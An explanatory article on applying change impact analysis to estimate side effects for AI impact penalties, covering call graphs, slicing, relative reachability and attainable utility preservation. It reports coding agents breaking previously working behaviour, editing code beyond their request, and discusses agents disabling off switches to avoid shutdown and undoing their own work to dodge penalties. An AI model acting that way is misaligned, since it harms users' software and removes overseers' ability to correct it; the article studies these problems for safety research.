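# Predicting the side effects of AI agents' actions with change impact analysis

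## Side effects, dependencies and impact sets

Change impact analysis is a family of software engineering techniques that predict which parts of a system a change will affect. Programmers use it to judge how much work a planned edit will take and what they will have to test again. Jönsson and Lindvall's *Impact Analysis* traces the idea to a 1972 paper. The techniques may now also have a use in AI safety. AI systems now edit code and operate software by themselves, and AI safety researchers have proposed subtracting from such a system's reward a penalty proportional to how much it changes the world around its task. The penalty can steer the system only if the effects of an action can be estimated before the system takes it. For source code, change impact analysis already produces estimates of roughly that kind.

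### How an edit breaks something else

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) traced a small case from start to finish in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. A coding agent, which is an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had already added three decorators to the library. A decorator is a label written above a function, and any one of these three was enough to register the function as a command.

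The next request was to let the three decorators stack on a single function, with no mention of using one alone. The agent was working in a fresh conversation with no record of its earlier work. It searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and decided there was nothing to preserve. It rewrote two of them so that they only stored a definition for the third to collect. Stacking worked, and all 41 application tests that the agent could see passed. But a rewritten decorator used alone no longer registered anything. Two hidden tests from the previous request, which had passed until then, failed and kept failing through the next eleven requests.

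A test that passes before a change and fails after it is a regression. The broken decorators are also a side effect, which is a change that an agent's action causes but its task did not call for. That label is debatable here, because the request described two of the decorators as contributing definitions and the third as completing the registration, and a hurried reader might take that as permission to drop the lone form. Five of the other models that Cuadron and Gupta tested kept the old behaviour on their first attempt, and four broke the same two tests. Analysing the code cannot settle what a task calls for, because that is often a matter of interpretation.

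Cuadron and Gupta picked the case for its clarity, but regressions are common throughout their data. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of real Python projects. Depending on the model, between 23% and 43% of attempts broke a passing test at some point in the chain. In 38.5% of the first failures in a chain, every test of the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so anyone who checked only the new feature would have accepted the work.

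An agent asked to fix a bug can go wrong in the same way. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes an older agent's repair to sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With one setting switched off, the library rejected ordinary points with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The agent's patch stopped the error under that setting even for points with imaginary coordinates, which the library should still have rejected.

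In each of these cases the damage spread along a dependency, where one part of a system relies on another. If a method that draws squares calls a method that draws lines, the first depends on the second. Dependencies can also be less visible. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) gives the example of a method that returns a sorted list. If a programmer changes the sorting criterion, every caller still runs and receives a list of the right type, but a caller that relied on the old order now does the wrong thing.

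The size of an edit, such as the number of lines changed, is also a poor measure of its impact. Jönsson and Lindvall recall that some of the most expensive programming errors known in 1983 each came from changing a single digit in a previously correct program.

Some side effects are unrequested edits, rather than effects that spread from a requested change. In a second case from Cuadron and Gupta, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was asked to add one method to a library called lkml. It noticed that two outdated tests for a neighbouring method were failing and tried to fix that method too, which broke two hidden tests. An impact analysis could have listed what depended on the second method, but not whether the agent should have edited it.

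### Predicted and actual impact sets

The standard definition of change impact analysis comes from Shawn Bohner. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) quotes him as describing it as "the determination of potential effects to a subject system" that would result from a proposed change. An earlier definition, published by Arnold and Bohner in *Impact Analysis* (1993), included both finding what to modify to accomplish a change and finding the change's potential consequences. A programmer planning work cares about both, but only the consequences matter for side effects.

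Arnold and Bohner also supplied the terms for the sets used in impact analysis. An analysis starts with the parts that someone plans to change. It then repeatedly applies rules about what affects what until it finds no more parts. The result is the predicted impact set, which some papers call the estimated or candidate impact set. The actual impact set contains the parts that turn out to be affected.

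Researchers define "affected" differently, and every accuracy figure in the field depends on the definition used. Arnold and Bohner counted the objects that programmers modified while carrying out the change. Musco and colleagues count the tests that fail. *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis* (Cai and Santelices, 2015) counts methods that behave differently in runs before and after the change, because some statement computes another value or runs in only one of the two. Stengg and colleagues hand-labelled each altered piece of code in 263 commits (recorded sets of edits) from 22 Java projects as a "seed" that carried out the request, a consequence of a seed, or unrelated.

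The same code can be in the actual impact set by one of these standards and outside it by another. Suppose a programmer changes the sorting method and then rewrites a caller so that it keeps working. The caller is in the set if we count modified code, but not if we count failing tests, because no test fails. Sets of modified code therefore include some repairs that people made to prevent side effects, and an agent that skips those repairs will cause the side effects. The behavioural standard is closest to what an impact penalty would need, though it also counts differences that nobody minds.

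Two numbers describe how well a prediction matches the outcome. Write P for the predicted impact set, A for the actual one, A ∩ P for the parts that are in both, and vertical bars for the number of parts in a set. Then:

precision = |A ∩ P| / |P|

recall = |A ∩ P| / |A|

Precision is the share of the predicted parts that the change really affects. Recall is the share of the really affected parts that the analysis predicted. The F-score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

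F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Musco and colleagues illustrate the sets with a toy arithmetic program. Its multiplication method, mul, has a test called testMul. A power method, pow, calls mul and has a test called testPow. A third method, op, has a test called testOp. It also calls mul, but through reflection, meaning the program looks up the method to call at run time. The source code therefore contains no ordinary call from op to mul.

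Now somebody introduces a fault into mul. The analysis uses a call graph, which records the calls between methods. Starting at mul, it traces calls back from each method to its callers and reaches testMul and testPow, which form the predicted impact set. When the tests run, testMul and testOp fail, and these form the actual impact set.

| Test | Predicted to fail | Actually fails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
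| testMul | yes | yes | correct prediction |
| testPow | yes | no | false alarm |
| testOp | no | yes | miss |

One of the two predicted tests fails, so precision is 1/2. One of the two failing tests was predicted, so recall is also 1/2, and so is the F-score.

The false alarm occurs because a path in the graph shows only that a fault could reach testPow. The fault may, for instance, alter only products that testPow never computes. The miss occurs because the graph has no link between op and mul, so reading the graph more cautiously would not have prevented it.

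False alarms and misses also do different kinds of harm. Cai and Santelices point out that false alarms waste the time of developers who inspect them, while misses threaten the quality of the software. For an agent facing a penalty, a false alarm would discourage a harmless edit, and a miss would let a harmful one go unpenalized. Software engineers often call a prediction "safe" if it contains every real impact, however many false alarms it includes. Predicting that everything will change meets this standard but is useless. If a change affects 2 parts out of 100, such a prediction has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.02 and an F-score of about 0.04. This is a practical problem, since Arnold and Bohner expected the analyses of their day to flag the entire system in about 30% of cases, and proposed 5% as a goal.

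Average precision and average recall can hide poor predictions for individual changes. If one change has precision 1 and recall 0.2, and another has precision 0.2 and recall 1, both averages are 0.6, but each change has an F-score of only 0.33. Cai and Santelices often found high precision with low recall, or the reverse, in real programs.

The toy example went rather well by current standards. The best system that Stengg and colleagues tested in November 2026, which combines source code analysis with three cooperating language-model agents, reached an F-score of 33.3% on their hand-labelled commits. This figure is not directly comparable with one for failing tests, because they scored the system against code that developers had modified, but it suggests how hard the problem remains. Human predictions can also be far off. Jönsson and Lindvall cite a study of an industrial project in which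 practitioners underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three.

### Before the change and after it

Cai and Santelices distinguish two kinds of impact analysis. Predictive analysis runs on the unmodified program, before anyone knows what the change will be. Descriptive analysis runs after the change and compares the new version with the old.

In its pure form, predictive analysis takes only the location of the coming change as input, such as the method mul. Following the calls backwards from mul gives the same result whether the edit reverses a sign or renames a local variable. The prediction has to cover every edit that someone might make there, so some of its false alarms would remain even if the graph were perfect. Descriptive analysis uses the edit itself and can be far more exact.

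However, descriptive analysis comes too late to guide a choice, because an agent has to compare actions before taking any of them. An agent choosing among three possible edits needs to estimate the consequences of each, but descriptive analysis covers only the edit the agent makes, and only after its consequences have occurred.

Source code is easy to copy, so an agent can make an edit in a scratch copy of a project, run the tests, see what breaks and discard the copy. A description of the edit's effects on the copy then serves as a prediction for the real project. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) runs its impact analysis after the agent has drafted an edit and before it commits it. An agent can't test sending an email this way, because it can't undo the email once it has gone out.

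A rehearsal also reveals only what somebody has thought to check. The agent in the cleo case rehearsed by running the tests it had, and they passed because the two that would have caught the problem were not among them. Cuadron and Gupta found the same pattern on a larger scale. Their agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for submissions overall. A method that can point to code no available test covers would therefore still be useful.

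### Reward and the estimate it needs

Proposals to penalize impact come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to collect as much reward, a numerical score, as it can over time. The state describes everything relevant about the world at a given moment. The agent takes an action, which may change the state, and then receives a reward that depends on the resulting state. For a coding agent, the state would include every file in the project, an action would be an edit or a command, and the reward might be 1 when the tests for the current request pass and 0 otherwise.

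The cleo edit earns full marks under that reward because the new test passed and the reward does not count the lone decorators. Adding them to the reward by hand would fix this case, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why this approach does not scale. A designer can fairly easily specify what a task requires, but can hardly list everything else that should stay the same. An impact penalty substitutes for that list by lowering the reward according to how far the resulting state is from a baseline, usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

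To choose between actions under such a penalty, an agent must estimate the penalty for each one before it acts. Lindner and colleagues treat the ability to predict consequences as fundamental to minimizing side effects. Prediction is comparatively easy in the small simulated worlds where researchers usually study these penalties, but harder in a software project with thousands of interdependent methods. There, the closest thing to a forecast is a predicted impact set, which lists the parts that may change, but not how much they may change or whether anyone would object. Can impact sets supply the estimates that impact penalties require, given the precision and recall of existing techniques?

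## What an impact penalty needs to know

Most of the impact penalties that researchers have proposed fit one formula, which Lindner and colleagues use to compare them:

reward = specified reward − λ · d(state, baseline)

The specified reward is the ordinary reward for the task, and the baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure, d, quantifies how far the actual state is from the baseline. The scale λ (β in some papers) sets the penalty subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

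Suppose a quick edit earns a reward of 1 with a deviation of 0.5, and a more careful edit earns 0.9 with a deviation of 0.1. With λ at 0.2, the quick edit scores higher, 0.9 to 0.88. With λ at 1, the careful edit scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5. With λ at 10, both scores are negative, so the agent does best by leaving the code alone.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) imagine an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would stop it from breaking eggs. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, and the agent can still be deterred from walking through a vase to save a few seconds.

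The simplest deviation measure would count every difference between the two states, so it could penalize sliding a box across a room as much as wedging it permanently into a corner. The three best-known methods instead measure what the agent could still do afterwards.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start from state reachability, which is whether an agent can still bring about a given state of the world. (It is easy to confuse with graph reachability. In a call graph, a change that reaches more methods has a larger potential impact, whereas here a damaging action leaves fewer states within reach.) For any two states x and y, they define:

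R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the chance of ever getting from x to y. If γ is slightly below 1, states that take longer to reach count for a little less.

One could penalize the agent by 1 − R(current state; baseline), which is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. The trouble is that any irreversible change pushes this penalty to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability averages the loss over all possible states:

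d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over every state x in the set S of possible states. The max with 0 means that only losses count.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases, either of which the agent can break. The world has four possible states. If the agent does nothing, it could still bring about all of them. After it breaks vase 1, two are gone:

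| State | Reachable if the agent does nothing | Reachable after vase 1 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | yes | no |
| Only vase 1 broken | yes | yes |
| Only vase 2 broken | yes | no |
| Both vases broken | yes | yes |

With γ at 1, the penalty is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. With γ at 0.99 it is (1 + 0.99)/4, or just under 0.5.

Breaking both vases leaves one of the four states reachable, for a penalty of 0.75. In a room with more vases, breaking k of them makes a fraction 1 − 1/2^k of the states unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.999 for ten, and hardly more for a hundred, so it grows with the damage but quickly levels off. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could correct this if someone supplied the weights.

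The calculation also becomes enormous. A world described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states and about a million pairs of states to check. Forty such facts give over a trillion states. Krakovna and colleagues concede that the exact form is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, a small simulated board where an agent moves between squares.

### Attainable utility and future tasks

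Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals rather than states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which are scoring rules for goals other than the agent's own. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the total discounted reward it could collect under that rule if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the formulas are:

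penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

In the two-vase world, suppose the auxiliary goals are to keep vase 1 intact and to keep vase 2 intact, each worth 1 while the agent can still achieve it. Breaking vase 1 lowers the first value from 1 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. Dividing the penalty of 1 by the scale of 2 gives a scaled penalty of 0.5. This matches relative reachability only by coincidence. With a hundred vases and a goal for each, breaking one would give a scaled penalty of 0.01. The size of an AUP penalty depends heavily on which goals are in the set.

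AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains to deter agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than if people had switched it off, so a penalty on losses alone would do nothing to discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also get in the way of desirable changes.

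The third method pays a bonus for what the agent preserves. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is now the number of steps to goal state i. F(i) is the probability that the next task has that goal, and the paper treats all states as equally likely goals. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If γ is close to 1, breaking vase 1 cuts the final bonus from about β to about β/2, because two of the four possible next tasks can no longer be completed.

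By itself, this bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. If a diner is about to eat some sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. The paper's remedy is to imagine a second copy of the agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent then gets credit for a future task only when both copies have completed it, so V_i becomes the expected value of γ^max(N, N′), where N′ is the number of steps the second copy needs. In a world without randomness, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

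### Where the gridworlds got the answers

All three methods must be given four things: how actions change the state, what would happen if the agent did nothing, which states or goals to preserve, and how large to make the penalty. These are easy to provide in a gridworld.

| Input | Relative reachability | AUP | Future tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of actions | Observed moves, on the assumption of no randomness | Trial and error, or a perfect model | Trial and error |
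| Effects of doing nothing | Perfect model | Trial and error, or a perfect model | The agent's own experience of waiting |
| States or goals | States the agent had met | 30 random auxiliary rewards | 10 sampled goal states |
| Size of the penalty | Best of eight values | 0.67 by default | Highest of eight values that left the task achievable |

Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight values by scoring each on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, which already included the side effect. This is a fair way to test whether a formula can work at all, but nobody has such a score for a side effect they did not anticipate.

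With these inputs, the formulas did what they should. In one test, the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere it can still be moved. Agents with the plain difficulty-of-return penalty took the short route, because either push made the exact starting state unreachable. Agents with relative reachability or AUP's measure took the longer route.

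Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests, which included the box, a person in the way and an off switch. An ordinary learning agent failed three, relative reachability failed two, and the full version of AUP passed all five. These results are limited evidence about which measure is better, because the versions tested also used different baselines and only AUP penalized gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass with their design choices. More surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others.

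The future-tasks experiments show how soon the bonus becomes too hard to compute exactly. Exact versions of the bonus eliminated side effects in the vase test, the box test and a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, but the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three of each. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the bonus could handle the larger puzzle. It averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

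Researchers then tested AUP in a much larger setting. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The paper noted in its conclusion that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. About six months later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on SafeLife levels with billions of possible states.

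The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells and lost none for damaging green patterns along the way. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward. To create it, they let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could earn, and then 3.9 million steps on the task with the penalty switched on. To score side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end with what they would have been without the agent.

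| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 27.8% | higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build, cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Remove | about 75% | about the same |

These reductions are real, and they came from a reward that carried no information about green cells, but they are fragile. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, which Turner and colleagues could not explain, and the agent stopped moving at high values of λ. They also tested the agents on the levels they had trained them on. An agent with a cruder penalty, which penalized any cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing when cells appeared at random.

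Nobody had to give the penalized agent a model of SafeLife, because it had five million steps in which it could learn by wrecking patterns without consequence. A coding agent could perhaps learn the same way in scratch copies of a project, but live systems have no such place to practice unless somebody builds one.

### Attempts with language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), published five years after the SafeLife work, says that impact measures still apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. The measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, and an agent working in the open world never sees all of it. Osogami would rather limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row by itself.

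Two papers from 2026 were able to apply penalties to language-model agents by dropping the comparison of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the outline of AUP but replaces the learned Q-values with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple hand-written checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a conservative default, such as deferring to a person. The method therefore doesn't need to learn what the agent could achieve under every auxiliary goal.

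Overman and Bayati also have an answer to the problem of choosing λ. The designer names an acceptable rate of violations, α, and a step size, η. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean action lowers it by 0.005, so λ holds steady when one action in twenty is a violation. In tests on text-based games and a modified coding benchmark, the violation rates were close to the targets. This is the best answer so far to the objection that nobody knows how to set λ. But the update requires each violation to be detected, and a guarantee about the long-run average doesn't rule out a single severe violation, such as deleting a customer's only backup. The overseers also have to score each action by predicting its harm from a description, so the difficulty of prediction remains.

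In *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a program checks each action as the agent takes it and subtracts a penalty if the action breaks a fixed rule, for instance by deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for one trained only on whether it completed the task. Both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result is little help in predicting how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's task success. Li and Shi also found that training on a penalty with no reward for success cut task success to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the surest way to avoid breaking rules.

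However, writing the rules requires listing in advance what should not happen, and impact penalties were supposed to make that list unnecessary. Any such check would probably have allowed the edit that broke cleo's decorators, since coding agents are expected to rewrite functions.

Perhaps a language model could write the missing world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models could turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models with explicit states, actions and outcomes. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a valid model, but only 28 matched the reference, and the average F-score for structure was 0.366. Some mismatches are legitimate, because a model can describe the same game in more or less detail. Others are errors. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description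 had ruled out, and its model had 101 states.

Mistakes like these would directly affect a penalty. If a model of the two-vase world wrongly let the agent glue vase 1 back together, the undiscounted penalty for breaking it would fall from 0.5 to zero. Djaffal and colleagues did not calculate penalties from the generated models, so the typical size of the error is unknown. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a less ambitious approach that skips the full model and sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them.

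### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline has caused more problems than any other part of the formula. A penalty that uses the starting state, the most obvious baseline, counts every change against the agent, even the movement of a clock's hands. In the sushi gridworld, agents with this baseline and either relative reachability or AUP's measure took the dish off the conveyor belt before the diner could eat it.

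A better candidate is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent no longer gets a penalty for the diner's meal, but the penalty can encourage offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

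Turner and colleagues solve this with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by returning it.

But people want some kinds of offsetting. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close it. The paper therefore returns to comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted. To prevent the bad kind of offsetting, it relies on a task reward that continues for as long as the rescued vase is safe.

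Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of finishing. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal graph, which records what causes what. The agent could not undo the effects of completing the task, but it could undo its other effects. For example, a coding agent could delete its temporary files but not revert its bug fix. They leave open how to do this for tasks without an end point.

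Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. The baseline then includes the crash, so, as Krakovna and colleagues note, an agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it. A designer can pick a safer default, such as following the road, but has to work out a new one for each kind of task. This problem mostly disappears for edits to source code, because files that nobody touches stay as they are.

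Some effects take time to show. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it shatters, the stepwise baseline already includes the fall. The standard response is to simulate what follows the action and what follows doing nothing, then compare the two at a later step. Without this simulation, AUP failed its off-switch test. Turner and colleagues calculate that, in a simple case, disabling the switch would incur a penalty of 1, whereas comparison with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the value of γ they used.

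Simulation needs a model that is accurate several steps ahead and an assumption about what the agent does next. AUP assumes the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent plans to jump and then land safely, this simulation includes only the jump, so they recommend simulating what the agent would really do.

In chaotic environments, almost any action changes almost everything. An agent that walks across a field alters next month's weather, and a penalty that counts this will either stop the agent from acting or, if λ is low enough, fail to restrain it. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them. One response is to describe the state more coarsely. Another, which Lindner and colleagues take from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare how likely each outcome is given the agent's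 actions with how likely it is given the baseline. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had built this.

The future-tasks paper, by contrast, argues for comparing the agent's actions with what would have happened on that particular occasion. Suppose a person is due to walk through a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. An agent could prevent every such accident and break the vase itself 10% of the time, leaving the probability of a broken vase unchanged. The paper's comparison would catch this, but the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to make it outside a simulator. Probabilities seem more realistic for live systems, where nobody can replay the same day, even though they would miss a case like this one.

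### Harm and mere change

Even a perfect forecast of every change would not show which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. No value of the penalty weight λ fixes this, because the system shuts down the plant if λ is high and can still produce toxic waste if it is low. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because the removal also counts as a change.

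AUP is a partial remedy because a designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about. But choosing them well means specifying values across every situation the agent might meet, which is close to the problem the penalty was meant to avoid. Lindner and colleagues more modestly propose treating a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask a person. This seems the most practical reply, at least where these requests are rare enough that people keep reading them.

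### A checklist for predictors

The designer has to choose λ. A predictor would have to supply the estimates used in the rest of the formula for every action under consideration. An impact set is most directly relevant to the first item.

1. What the action would change, including parts of the world that the agent does not touch directly.
2. What would change anyway if the agent did nothing, or followed some other safe default.
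3. Which effects would appear only later, and what the agent is likely to do in the meantime.
4. Which states or goals the action would put out of reach, and how hard it would be to reverse.
5. How large the effect is, on a scale that allows comparison between actions and keeps rising as the damage grows.
6. How likely each effect is.
7. Which effects belong to the task, and which of the others anyone would mind.

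## Static analysis of source code dependencies

Static analysis can estimate what else an edit to source code would change. It examines the code without running it, records which parts depend on which others, and traces those dependencies outwards from the planned edit.

### Building and searching a call graph

The simplest graph for this purpose is the call graph. Building one and using it to predict impact takes five steps:

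1. Read the source files and create a node for every method, including the tests.
2. Go through the body of each method. For every call, work out which method the call refers to and add a link from the caller to that method.
3. Start at the method that is about to change and follow the links backwards to its callers.
4. Do the same from each newly found caller, skipping methods already visited, until nothing new turns up.
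5. Return all the methods found, or only the tests among them if the aim is to predict which tests will fail.

Inheritance complicates the second step. In Java and similar languages, a class can inherit methods from a parent class and override them, which means replacing them with its own versions. Suppose the class Shape has a method called area, and its subclass Circle overrides it. A third method, totalArea, calls area on each shape in a list. The code declares the items in the list as Shapes, so a basic call graph links totalArea only to Shape.area. But when the program runs, the call runs Circle.area for any circles in the list. The basic graph has no path from Circle.area back to totalArea, so it doesn't show that breaking Circle.area can affect totalArea.

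Class hierarchy analysis fixes this by adding a link from each method to every method that overrides it. A backwards search from Circle.area now reaches Shape.area and then totalArea, but it also reaches every other method that calls area on a Shape, including one that only handles squares.

Methods can also affect each other without any call between them. One method might store a tax rate in a field (a variable that belongs to an object or class), and another might later read the field to print an invoice. Musco and colleagues make the field a node too, and add links from each method that reads the field to the field, and from the field to each method that writes it. A backwards search from the method that sets the tax rate then reaches the field, and then the method that prints the invoice.

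None of these links help find effects on the methods that an edited method calls. Those methods may receive different values after the edit, but a search through the edited method's callers will not find them. This matters little for predicting failed tests, because a test of a called method calls it directly with its own values. A penalty on changed behaviour, however, would need a search in both directions, which can quickly cover much of a program.

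### Predicting which tests fail

To test how well such predictions work, Musco and colleagues compared four call graphs on ten open-source Java projects totaling about 454,000 lines of code. An existing tool, JavaPDG, produced one graph. Their own tool produced the other three: a basic graph, one with class hierarchy links, and one with both class hierarchy and field links.

They then introduced small faults into the projects, one at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus, an "and" with an "or", or a number with its absolute value. About 17,000 of these changes made at least one test fail. As in their toy arithmetic program, the failing tests formed the actual impact set.

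The table gives the average precision and recall in five of the projects for one kind of change, altering a comparison such as "less than".

| Project | Basic graph | With class hierarchy | With class hierarchy and fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Lang | 0.67 / 0.94 | 0.64 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 0.98 |
| Sonarqube | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.86 |
| Joda-Time | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.93 | 0.37 / 0.95 |
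| JGit | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.88 | 0.15 / 0.94 |
| Gson | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.17 / 0.94 | 0.15 / 0.95 |

Across all the projects, adding class hierarchy links to the graph raised the share of changes for which it predicted every failing test by about 15 percentage points, and adding field links raised it by about 5 more. The gain from class hierarchy links was 49 points in Gson but under 2 in two other projects, presumably because some programmers use inheritance much more than others.

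The extra links also produced false alarms. Musco and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that the basic graph offers the best balance of precision and recall. But its lead is narrow. Across 50 combinations of project and kind of change, the basic graph had the best F-score in 18, while the class hierarchy graph beat it in 16 and roughly matched it in 10. The F-score weighs precision and recall equally, so if a missed effect is much worse than a false alarm, the class hierarchy graph looks like the better choice for a project such as Joda-Time, where it raises recall from 0.54 to 0.93. JavaPDG's graph did worst, mainly because it often had no node for the changed method. In some cases, more than half of the changes had no node and therefore scored zero.

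Accuracy depended more on the project than on the kind of change, so results from one project are a poor guide to results on another. With the class hierarchy graph, precision ranged from 0.09 for arithmetic changes in Gson to 0.79 for absolute-value changes in Sonarqube.

The averages again hide poor predictions for individual changes. Gson's averages of 0.43 and 0.58 would combine to an F-score of 0.49, but the F-scores for individual changes averaged only 0.21. The basic graph predicted exactly the right tests for at most 43% of the changes in any combination, and for only 1% or 2% in Gson. For one fault in Commons Lang, the graph predicted that 30 tests would fail. Seven of them did, as did seven others it had not predicted.

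Precision would probably be lower for a coding agent, because the experiment left out changes that broke no test. For a harmless change, every predicted failure is a false alarm, and most of an agent's edits are hopefully harmless. On the other hand, the experiment counts a real effect as a false alarm when a test runs the affected code without checking the result. The results also contain some noise, because tests in Commons IO that ran in parallel sometimes failed when they used the same files.

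Call graphs are at least fast to build and query. Building the basic graph took less than 11 seconds for every project, and each prediction took under a millisecond, while running the tests took between 3 seconds and 6.5 minutes. An agent could check thousands of possible places to edit in the time it takes to run one set of tests. But the prediction is the same for any two edits to the same method.

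### Slicing

Program slicing can tell such edits apart because it works with individual statements. A forward slice contains every statement that a given statement could affect. It follows data dependencies, where one statement uses a value that another computed, and control dependencies, where one statement determines whether another runs. Take a short piece of code that works out the tax and shipping on an order:

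```
1  rate = 0.2
2  total = price * quantity
3  tax = total * rate
4  shipping = 5
5  if total > 100:
6      shipping = 0
7  print(tax)
8  print(shipping)
```

A change to the tax rate on line 1 affects line 3, which uses the rate, and line 7, which prints the result. It cannot affect shipping. A change to line 2 affects lines 3 and 5 through data, line 6 through control (because line 5 determines whether line 6 runs), and then lines 7 and 8. Changing line 2 has a larger potential impact than changing line 1.

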